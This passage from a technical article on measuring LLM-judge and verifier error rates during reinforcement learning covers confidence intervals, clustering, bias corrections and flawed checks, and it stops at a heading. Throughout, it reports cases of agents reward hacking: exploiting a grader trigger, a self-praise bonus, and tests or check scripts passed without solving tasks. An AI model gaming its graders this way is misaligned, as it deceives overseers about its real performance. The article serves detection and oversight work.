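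Egashira and colleagues also measured the flawed grader's false positive rate, using only the steps that relied on that grader. In most cases it still rose to 1, because the agent kept producing the trigger but had learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both graders. Once every output contained the trigger, the flawed grader passed everything, and the agent learned nothing from those steps. It learned arithmetic only from the exact steps, which explains why the result looked like a delay.

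The agent's accuracy was recovering while the grader's false positive rate was as high as it could be. A trainer who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that the grader was sound and stopped using the exact grader, leaving only one that passed everything, while a trainer who saw only the error rate would have thought that the agent was failing. Trainers need both numbers, and checked tasks supply both because the check's results also show how often the agent truly succeeds.

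The repair worked because the exact grader could grade the same questions that the flawed grader got wrong. In a run that mixes maths with research reports, the exact grader can reward the maths correctly, but it never grades the reports. Its rewards might still help with the reports if they discourage a habit that the agent has on both kinds of task, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The experiment also qualifies the 8.75% example. In that example, the agent used the feature on one kind of task and not the other, so rewards from the check kept the audit's reading low. In the alternation runs, the agent could not tell from a question which grader would mark it. It wrote the trigger every time, and the false positive rate reflected the full extent of the problem.

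### Checks that cover every task but cost too much to run

The judged tasks so far have been ones that no program can check. In some settings, every task has a check, and the trainer uses a judge only because the check is slow or expensive. The trainer can then run the check on a random sample of rollouts and use the judge's error rate on that sample to estimate its error rate on all rollouts. This estimate is subject to sampling error, but it doesn't require assuming that the checked tasks are similar to the judged ones. The logs look alike in both settings, since some rollouts have two grades and the rest have one.

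In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents propose changes to machine-learning programs. Checking a change means making it, training the model and seeing whether its score improves, which can take a lot of computation. To reduce this computation, Bai and colleagues trained two critics, language models that read descriptions of the old and new approaches and predict whether the change will improve the score, leave it the same or lower it. A summarizer first removes persuasive claims from the description, so that the agent can't sway the critic by promoting its idea. On about 1,500 ideas with known outcomes, the critics were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

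Bai and colleagues then used a critic as the judge while training an agent to propose better ideas. In each step, the agent produced 16 ideas for each of 16 starting programs, and the critic voted 16 times on each idea. If at most three votes differed from the majority, the majority verdict decided the reward. Otherwise, they ran the experiment and used the real result. They ran 36.3% of the ideas, so a budget of 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of about 40. With the longer training, the average score rose from 19.57 to 25.21 for an agent with 9 billion parameters and from 19.29 to 24.55 for one with 35 billion.

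That is a good way to spend the experiments on training, but it doesn't produce a random sample. Bai and colleagues ran the ideas about which the critic was unsure, and a critic makes more mistakes on those. On their benchmark, a rule like this one sent about 30% of ideas to the check and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. To see what that does to an error rate, take a somewhat better critic than theirs, which is wrong on 200 of 1,000 ideas:

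| | Ideas | Critic's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes divided, experiment run | 300 | 140 | 47% |
| Votes agree, critic's verdict used | 700 | 60 | 9% |
| All ideas | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A trainer who computed the error rate from the experiments that were run would get 47%, more than twice the overall rate. The 60 errors that affect the agent's rewards are all among the ideas that nobody ran, so the trainer would see none of them.

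This matters most for exploitable errors. If some phrase in a proposal reliably convinces the critic, its votes will agree, the idea will skip the experiment and the agent will get the reward. As the agent learned to use the phrase, the critic would look more certain and the trainer would run fewer experiments. There is no sign that this happened in Bai and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test, they trained an agent on a critic's verdicts alone for up to 160 steps, and its real performance generally kept improving on the two tasks tested. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents took more than 450 steps to start exploiting a bonus for self-praise.

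A small random sample would close the gap with few extra experiments. In each step, about 163 of the 256 ideas skip the experiment. Testing a random 5% of those would add about 8 experiments to the 93 already planned. A total of 10,000 experiments would then last about 99 steps instead of 108, and would include about 800 tests of the critic's high-confidence verdicts. The trainer has to pick the ideas after the agent has written them, by a method that ignores their content, because otherwise the sample could again overrepresent one kind of idea.

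Randomly chosen checks are not necessarily the most useful for training the agent. *When Self-Belief Misleads*, a paper in Gupta and Joshi's survey, examines training without an answer key. It reports that supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the problems were targeted, but not when they were chosen at random. A trainer who wants to train the agent well and also know the judge's error rate may need to split the checks, using most of them where they improve the rewards and a few on a random sample.

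None of this is possible when only some kinds of task have a check. With the *Olmo 3* mixture, a trainer could double-grade every rollout on the checked tasks and know the judge's error rate on them almost exactly, but those tasks would still differ from chat, however many were graded. The closest substitute is to have people grade a random sample of the chat answers. Similarly, in crowdsourcing, experts can validate selected answers from workers. People are slow and make mistakes, but they can grade the same chat answers as the judge.

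### What published runs have done

The research that Gupta and Joshi reviewed doesn't appear to include a run of the whole procedure, with a real judge, a mixture of checked and judged tasks, and an error rate that the trainer follows during training. They searched for work published up to September 2026, and they list measuring a verifier's errors on the agent's own outputs during training as an open problem. They also conclude that there are no studies yet of agentic verification in training, and that the evidence comes from audits of finished models and graders. The exploit in the *Gaia2* experiments is a partial exception, but the *Gaia2* developers describe it in a few sentences and give no error rate. Gupta and Joshi note that their search may have missed work that uses other terms. Developers may also run audits that they never publish.

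Several projects have done parts of this. Egashira and colleagues graded every rollout twice, but they planted the errors themselves and every task had a check. Cai and colleagues came close to an audit during training, but they used a language model to check the rules that graded the agent. Those rules set the training rewards by comparing answers, and about 10% of the answers they rejected went to a small language model. Cai and colleagues used its verdicts to estimate how often the rules rejected correct answers, then corrected the updates accordingly. In a test where the rules rejected answers in certain formats, the corrected agent scored 31.2 and the uncorrected one 20.4. The method estimates only false negatives, because it doesn't recheck answers that the rules accept.

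Among large models, *Kimi K2* has the most suitable setup, because its developers continuously update the judge with the agent's latest rollouts from checked tasks. They want the judge's standards to keep up with the agent, and they expect its better judgment to carry over to judged tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a case that supports continued updating, in which a reward model trained beforehand became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. Kimi K2's rollouts from checked tasks could also provide the judge's error rate if the developers recorded its grades before each update, because afterward the judge would be grading examples it had trained on.

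Updating the judge in this way makes its error rate harder to interpret. The judge practises on maths and code with known answers, so its mistakes there should become rarer, whether or not it gets better at judging short stories. If the error rate on checked tasks fell from 20% to 5%, the developers couldn't tell how much better the judge had become at judging stories. They could reduce this problem by reserving some types of checked task for measurement and never updating the judge on them.

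Gupta and Joshi recommend that future studies report the false positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. This is much less work than an audit at every step, and it would have revealed the exploited verifiers in many of the experiments they review. But two measurements can't show when the errors began to grow, and the second comes too late for the trainer to stop the run or change the judge.

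## Turning disagreements into an error rate

The audited run described earlier double-grades 64 rollouts per step, so four steps yield 256. Suppose that the agent failed 80% of them and that the two sets of grades compare as follows:

| | Check: success | Check: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 48 | 41 |
| Judge: fail | 3 | 164 |
| Total | 51 | 205 |

The judge passed 41 of the 205 failures, so its false positive rate is 20%. It failed 3 of the 51 successes, so its false negative rate is 5.9%. Both rates rely on the check always being right, which the next section examines.

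A single step may contain only a handful of failures, so the trainer should add up the counts over several steps before dividing the failures the judge passed by the total failures. If the judge passes both failures in one step and 4 of the 40 failures in the next, the average of the two steps' rates is 55%. The pooled rate is 6 of 42, or 14%, which is much closer to the 10% rate in the step with most of the failures.

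### How uncertain the rate is

Another 205 failures from the same agent would have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true error rates compatible with the count. For 41 errors in 205 failures, the 95% interval is 15% to 26%.

The interval for the false positive rate widens as the agent improves, because false positives can occur only on failed rollouts. When the agent fails 10% of its rollouts, 256 double-graded rollouts contain about 26 failures. If the judge passes 5 of those, the estimate is 19%, almost the same as before, but the interval runs from 8.5% to 38%. The trainer could not tell whether the true rate had halved or doubled. The estimate of the false negative rate becomes more precise as successes increase. Three errors in 51 successes give an interval of 2% to 16%, while 12 errors in 230 successes give 3% to 9%.

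These are Wilson intervals, named after a formula from 1927. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent rollouts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on the central limit theorem and works badly on small samples. For 5 errors in 26 failures, it gives 4% to 34%. If the judge makes no errors, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, across thousands of simulated small evaluations, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 5 errors in 26, a Bayesian interval that starts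 by treating all rates as equally likely is 8.6% to 38%, nearly identical to Wilson's.

Even an audit that finds no errors leaves some doubt about the judge's error rate. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failures has a 4.6% chance of getting all 60 of 60 independent failures right ($0.95^{60} = 0.046$), so 60 correct verdicts are barely enough to rule out a rate of 5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 correct verdicts.

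### Rollouts of the same task

These intervals all assume the rollouts are independent, but the agent attempts each task several times. The attempts often share a method, a format or a mistake, so a judge that misjudges one is more likely to misjudge the others. If the judge were always right on all eight attempts at a task or wrong on all eight, grading eight would give no more information about its error rate than grading one.

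The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within a task than between tasks, and 1 if every rollout of a task gets the same treatment. For $m$ rollouts per task and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly rule-based checkers' errors correlate across answers to the same problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 maths problems, and the correlation was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. The design effect is then $1 + 7 \times 0.53 = 4.7$, so 800 rollouts, eight on each of 100 tasks, count as only about 170 independent ones.

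A language-model judge may have a higher or lower correlation than these rules, so the trainer should estimate it from the run's own logs. The correlation can also vary between types of task. Xin found values close to 0 for answers with units or percent signs and 0.69 for answers with square roots. A stable estimate also needs enough tasks. For answers that were large numbers, the correlation was 0 with 29 problems and 0.66 with 243, so Xin reports only categories with at least 100 problems.

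Some of the correlation may come from difficulty, since a hard problem can produce eight errors and an easy one none. Xin doesn't separate this from the effect of a shared answer format. The distinction matters for correcting the agent's updates but has little effect on the width of the interval, because the trainer draws tasks at random and either cause makes the measured rate depend heavily on which tasks are drawn.

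The same problem arises when people evaluate finished models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of results within each group without a separate estimate of $\rho$. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

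Miller also calculates that, if questions vary evenly from impossible to trivial, going from four answers per question to eight reduces the variance by only a sixth, whereas doubling the number of questions halves it. A trainer can therefore make an audit more precise with the same number of judge calls by spreading them over more tasks. GRPO needs several attempts at each task, but the judge doesn't have to grade all of them on checked tasks where the check supplies the reward. Grading two rollouts from each of 400 tasks instead of eight from each of 100 still takes 800 judge calls, but with a correlation of 0.53, the design effect falls to 1.53, and the 800 rollouts count as about 520 independent ones instead of 170.

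### The audit share and the length of the window

Few runs can double-grade enough rollouts in one step to estimate the error rate precisely, so the trainer pools the most recent steps in a rolling window. The window has to be longer if a smaller share of rollouts is audited.

Suppose that the trainer wants to measure a false positive rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points. By the familiar formula, this takes about $1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 / 0.05^2 = 246$ independent failures. A step has 256 rollouts, four per task, and the agent fails half of them. If each failed rollout shares its task with two other failures on average, the design effect for failures is $1 + 2 \times 0.53 = 2.06$. The window then has to be about this long:

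| Audit share | Failures per step on checked tasks | Equivalent independent failures | Steps needed for ±10 points | Steps needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 15.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 13 | 6.2 | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 6 | 3.1 | 20 | 80 |

If the agent improves until it fails only 10% of its rollouts, each step has a fifth as many failures, so every window becomes about five times as long. With an audit share of 25%, measuring the rate to within 5 points then takes 80 steps. Measuring maths and code separately also lengthens the windows, because each type of task gets only part of the audit.

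Long windows are slow to register change because the average includes old steps. If the false positive rate rises by one point per step, from 10% to 60% over 50 steps, then on the last step a 16-step window gives 52.5%, a 40-step window 40.5% and an 80-step window 26%. The 80-step window has the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred 34 points below the true rate. A trainer who expects a rise as fast as the one Egashira and colleagues saw with the 10% margin is better off with a larger audit share than with a longer window.

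Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, smooth their running estimate with an exponential moving average, in which each step's weight shrinks as new steps arrive. This avoids the sudden jump when an unusual step drops out of a fixed window. As with a fixed window, there is still a compromise, because an average that gives new steps little weight is steady but slow to reflect changes.

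### Weighting an uneven sample

Pooling the counts works if every rollout had the same chance of being double-graded. If some had a higher chance, the trainer has to weight each double-graded rollout by one divided by its chance of selection. In the earlier critic example, the trainer's 300 experiments revealed 140 errors. A random 5% of the other 700 ideas would be 35. If the critic was wrong on 3 of those, each counts as 20 errors, for a total of 60 among the 700. Adding the 140 gives 200 errors in 1,000 ideas, which is the correct overall rate of 20%.

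However, with only 3 errors in 35, the Wilson interval is 3% to 22%, so the overall error rate could be from about 16% to 30%. Cai and colleagues weight their rechecks of rejected answers in the same way. If they recheck a tenth of the rejected answers, each wrongly rejected answer they find counts as ten.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

On judged tasks, the trainer sees only the share of rollouts that the judge passes. This isn't the share that succeeded, but the two error rates connect them. Let $p$ be the observed pass rate, $\theta$ the true success rate, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The judge passes most successes and some failures:

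$$p = \theta(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

The estimated success rate is the judge's pass rate minus its false positive rate, divided by Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If the judge passes 70% of rollouts, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 5%, the estimated success rate is $0.50 / 0.75$, or 67%.

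Here the correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With the same judge, other success rates produce larger gaps:

| True success rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% |

The judge overstates a weak agent's success rate and understates a very strong one's. An agent that improves from 10% to 80% appears to have gained 52.5 points instead of 70. When the true success rate is 80%, the judge's pass rate is exactly right, yet the judge still rewards a fifth of the failures. An accurate pass rate is therefore weak evidence that individual grades are correct. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, discussed below, a judge made 24 errors, but its 8 false positives offset half of its 16 false negatives, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

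Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language-model judges and derived a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used 10% of the votes to measure the errors of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and then estimated how often each of six models won. The correction brought the bias close to zero for all six. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

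Most of that width comes from dividing by J, which magnifies every error in the numerator. If the observed pass rate is off by 3 points, the corrected one is off by 4 points at J = 0.75 and by 10 points at J = 0.3. The rates are also uncertain. Suppose the 70% in the example comes from 768 judged rollouts and the error rates come from 205 failures and 51 successes. Even if all the rollouts were independent, the estimate of 67% would have a margin of error of about ±7 points.

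The formula can also give an impossible estimate. If the judge passes 15% of rollouts and its false positive rate is estimated at 20%, the corrected success rate is −7%. Either the counts are too small or the error rates come from rollouts that don't resemble the ones being corrected. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's accuracy on nonexistent items was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper reports the uncorrected rates as its main result.

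*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of review items were similar, and sets impossible values to zero. It computes intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which also suits an audit. The trainer samples whole tasks with replacement from the double-graded ones, recomputes the error rates and the corrected success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This accounts for the similarity of rollouts within a task and for tasks having different numbers of failures. The method still needs a reasonable number of tasks, because Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow on small samples.

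The trainer has to measure the judge's error rates on the same agent whose pass rate it is correcting. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, where the interval included zero. In one subject, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models gave a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. An agent after 500 steps may differ from its starting point as much as two separate models differ from each other, so the trainer should take the pass rate and the error rates from the same stretch of training.

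### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a more general method from 2023, corrects the judge's average grade without using the two error rates. The trainer computes that average on rollouts without a check and subtracts the average amount by which the judge was too generous on the double-graded ones. If the judge passes 70% of the unchecked rollouts, and passes 56% of the double-graded ones when only 52% succeeded, the estimate is 66%. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, which the trainer chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor judge harms the estimate less because the trainer can lower $\lambda$, and at $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the checks.

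Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the double-graded items are a random sample of all items. Their formulas give these margins for the judge in the example, with 256 double-graded rollouts, 768 that only the judge graded, and a true success rate of 67%. They treat all rollouts as independent:

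| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Checks alone, ignoring the judge | ±5.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ (0.60) | ±4.3 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge's 768 grades. If a trainer has an expensive check that could run on any task, as in Bai and colleagues' experiments, they can run it on a random sample of tasks and should prefer PPI++.

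In a run that mixes code repair with research reports, the agent may succeed much more often at one than at the other. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in that case, even if the judge's two error rates are the same on both kinds of task. Suppose that the agent succeeds at 40% of the checked tasks and 67% of the judged ones. The judge passes 50% of the checked tasks, which is 10 points too many, and 70% of the judged ones, which is only 3 points too many. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 10 points from 70% and arrives at 60%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 67%. If the judge's error rates differ between the two kinds of task, both methods are biased, as a later section discusses.

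### When the judge gives scores

When the judge gives scores, a cutoff lets the trainer use the same table as before. But the cutoff discards information that affects training, because GRPO still compares rollouts whose scores are all above the cutoff.

A pairwise ranking error captures this better. For a checked task with at least one success and one failure, it is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the judge gave the failure the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. If the successes scored 8 and 6 and the failures 7 and 3, the judge misranked one of the four pairs (6 against 7), so the ranking error is 25%. For a judge that gives only pass or fail, with the same error rates on every task, the ranking error equals $(1-J)/2$, which would be 12.5% for the judge with J = 0.75.

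Tasks on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contribute no pairs. In about 65% of Xin's groups of eight answers, every answer received the same reward, so only about a third of the problems would have been useful for this measure. Each rollout belongs to several pairs, so the trainer should calculate the interval by resampling tasks, not pairs.

Ranking ignores how far apart the scores are. If successes score 9 and failures score 8, the order is perfect, but a judge that sometimes gives a failure 10 for an unrelated reason can easily erase that one-point gap. The average score of successes minus the average score of failures measures the gap. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this difference is the counterpart of J.

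Neither measure shows what a particular score means. For that, the trainer can group the double-graded rollouts into score bands and find the share of each band that passed the check. With invented counts for 256 rollouts:

| Judge's score | Rollouts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 3–5 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 6–8 | 66 | 33 | 50% |
| 9–10 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The top band, scores of 9 and 10, matters most because training pushes the agent towards high scores. In this band, 30% of the rollouts had failed. The band contains few rollouts, so the interval for its success rate is wide, from 55% to 82%.

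The trainer can use the bands to estimate the success rate on rollouts that only the judge graded. If 10% of these rollouts fall in the lowest band, 20% in the next, 40% in the third and 30% in the highest, the estimate is $0.10 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.15 + 0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.70$, or about 44%. Chen and colleagues describe this as translating the judge's output into an expected truth, and show that the most precise estimators use this translation.

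A high score from the same judge is more likely to be right when the agent succeeds more often. A band table from early in training will therefore understate a better agent's success, and one from easy checked tasks will overstate success on hard judged tasks. Lee and colleagues note that the Rogan-Gladen correction extends to graded scales. This requires a larger table that gives the probability of each grade for work of each true quality. Building that table requires a check that can recognize several levels of quality and enough double-graded rollouts at every level.

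## When the check itself is wrong

The audit counts disagreements between the judge and the check, and a disagreement is the judge's mistake only if the check is right. Suppose that the agent produces 1,000 rollouts on checked tasks, that 600 of them are correct, and that the check wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. The judge in this example never makes a mistake:

| | Check: success | Check: failure |
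|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 540 | 60 |
| Judge: fail | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 |

The judge was right to pass the 60 rollouts in the upper right cell, but the audit counts them as false positives. As a result, a flawless judge has a measured false positive rate of 60 out of 460, or 13%.

This apparent rate depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same judge and the same check, it changes as follows:

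| Agent's true success rate | Apparent false positive rate of a flawless judge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% |

As the agent improves, the check wrongly rejects more correct rollouts, and fewer of its rejections are real failures. The trainer would see the judge's measured false-positive rate climb from 2% to 47% and could easily conclude that the agent was exploiting the judge.

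A check can also accept failed rollouts. If it passes 80 of the 400 failures in the example and rejects no correct work, a flawless judge will disagree with it on those 80 and appear to have a false negative rate of 12% (80 of 680). Wrong acceptances can also hide a judge's mistakes. If a judge passes 120 of the 400 failures, its actual false positive rate is 30%. When its mistakes are independent of the check's, it passes about 96 of the 320 failures that the check catches, and the audit correctly measures 30%. But if it passes all 80 of the failures that the check misses, the audit counts only its other 40 mistakes and measures 12.5% (40 of 320).

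### Answer matching

Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used programs on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong, and people confirmed its accuracy on a sample. At least 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers, depending on the program. For example, they rejected 45° where the reference was π/4. On general-science questions, whose answers vary more in form, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

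If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and the checking program accepts 86% of right answers, a flawless judge would appear to have a false positive rate of 17%. If the program accepts 47%, the middle result for science, the rate would appear to be 44%. The programs also rejected more right answers when a stronger model wrote the answers, so the apparent rate could rise further than the table above suggests as the agent improves.

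Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models regrade 226,000 maths answers that a common rule-based program had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these and found only one that was wrong. Measured against the program, a flawless judge would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of about 38.5% on this data, and probably more, because the figure leaves out correct answers that only one of the two models recognized. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

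Some answer checks accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. They also report that two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers that were all mathematically equal to the reference. A trainer who changes a setting during a run can therefore change the judge's measured error rate. The reference may also be wrong, as it is for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The check then rejects correct work and can accept work that repeats the reference's mistake.

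### Test suites

Tests cover only the behaviour their writers thought of, so they often accept programs that are wrong in some other way. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. For 14 of the tasks, or 28.5%, at least one wrong patch passed the tests. The model got a wrong patch past the tests in one round of attempts for nine of these tasks, and after receiving the failure logs for the other five.

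This figure is a share of tasks, and an agent trying to fix the bug will produce fewer wrong patches that pass than a model trying to fool the tests. To see whether ordinary agents benefit from weak tests, Rajan compared the results of 134 publicly submitted models. After adjusting for difficulty, Rajan found that their pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the others. Wrong patches that passed are a likely reason, but all 14 tasks came from two projects, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

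Adding tests can make a check worse. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 tasks whose existing tests accepted some wrong patches, and a language-model judge approved the new tests for 10 of them. When Rajan ran the new tests on the reference patches, 65 of 105 (61.9%) failed. One test required a function to decode HTML characters that it is supposed to encode. A trainer who had added these tests without running them first would have ended up rejecting correct patches.

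Tests in existing collections can also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports three tasks in SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks for training, whose tests require the old behaviour that the patch should change. Gupta and Joshi found a similar problem with MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Its original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. The extended tests had wrongly rejected the other half.

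### Checks on the environment's final state

A program that inspects the final state tests a list of conditions. If an agent is asked to move a meeting to Thursday and accidentally deletes Friday's meeting too, a program that checks only Thursday will pass it. If the agent completes the task in a way the program's writer didn't expect, the program may fail it.

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found both problems while studying checks for agents that operate a computer. The paper comes from Scale AI, which builds training tasks for such agents. In one task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to arrange a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that arranges it by a slightly different path, or with a minor difference in format, gets zero, the same score as an agent that never tried.

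To look for the opposite error, Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 checks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. They then corrupted the most important number in each of the deliverables from 38 tasks. None of the 38 checks failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it counted for so little in the weighted total that the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The minimum standard in *UI-Mate* might not have ruled out these checks either. It requires a check to reject the untouched document, which differs from a finished one in far more than a single number.

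In another comparison, Shi and colleagues found that their checks and their judge agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. This is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because a check can miss the same errors as the judge. For example, a check that ignores the headline figure in a financial memo will agree with a judge that missed an error in that figure. The comparison also leaves out the items the judge rejected.

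### Work that passes the tests but isn't acceptable

A check can test the instructions correctly and still pass work that the people who will use it would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, adjusted this figure for noise in the maintainers' decisions. It does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents, released between mid-2024 and mid to late 2025, could not revise their work after feedback as a human developer would.

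daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, says that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches. Their reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the core functionality. Damaged code and failed functionality are errors that better tests could have caught. Code quality is something that the tests were never meant to measure.

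A judge that applied the maintainers' standard perfectly would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, so its measured false negative rate in the audit would be about 50%. The trainer can avoid some of these false negatives by asking the judge separately whether the patch does what the task requires and whether it is well written, and comparing only the first answer with the check.

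Maintainers' approval is not a reliable standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies fixes for slow code. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the humans'. Of the 30 merged fixes it measured, 18 met its criterion for a real improvement and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

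### When the agent learns to satisfy the check

When the check decides the reward, the agent can learn to exploit the check's errors, just as it can learn to exploit a judge's. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles while keeping an exact measure of success out of the reward. For some models, the reward from the check rose while true success collapsed. By the end of training, one of them passed the check without solving the puzzle in over 96% of its outputs. This behaviour had appeared in about 1.2% of the examples it saw before reinforcement learning began. Without that earlier exposure, six of the eight models tested did not learn the behaviour and got better at the puzzles instead. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the behaviour even after the exposure.

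An audit using the 96% model's rollouts would be badly misleading. Suppose that in 100 of its rollouts, 96 satisfy the check without solving the puzzle and the other four are real solutions. A flawless judge passes the four and fails the 96, so the audit gives it a false negative rate of 96%. The check records no failures, so the trainer can't calculate a false positive rate. A trainer who trusted the check would think the judge had become far too strict, and might retrain it to pass the 96 false solutions. If the judge were fooled as well, it would agree with the check on every rollout and the audit would show no errors.

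Such extreme results are not typical. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of tool-using agents in which 13 leading models exploited the grading scripts at rates from 0% to 22.3%. But if the judge's apparent false negative rate jumps while the check's success rate climbs, the trainer should read some of the disputed rollouts before changing the judge.

### Reading the disagreements

The most direct remedy is to have a person settle the disagreements between the judge and the check. The check in the first example rejects 60 correct rollouts and catches all 400 failures. A judge with a false positive rate of 14.5% and a false negative rate of 5% passes 57 of the 60 and 58 of the 400, so the audit counts 115 false positives in 460 rejections, or 25%. Someone who reads those 115 rollouts will find that 57 are correct. Removing them from both counts leaves 58 errors in 403 rollouts, or 14.4%. This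 is slightly below 14.5% because the 403 still include three correct rollouts that the judge and the check both failed.

Reading the disagreements can't uncover failures that the judge and the check both passed, so the person also has to read a random sample of everything that passed both. This matters most for test suites and state checks, which often accept wrong results, and least for answer matching in maths, where nearly everything the program accepts is right.

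For short answers, a second check can do much of the reading. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained small language models only to decide whether an answer matches a reference. The models were more than 95% accurate on test sets labelled by people. The trainer can send only the rejected answers to such a model, which recovers many of the right ones and leaves the reliable acceptances alone. The agent's outputs might fool this second check too, because it is still a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested several kinds of trick, such as stray symbols and gibberish. One version of xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in any of the main categories, while a general-purpose maths model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted up to 77.9%.

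### Estimating the check's error from a sample

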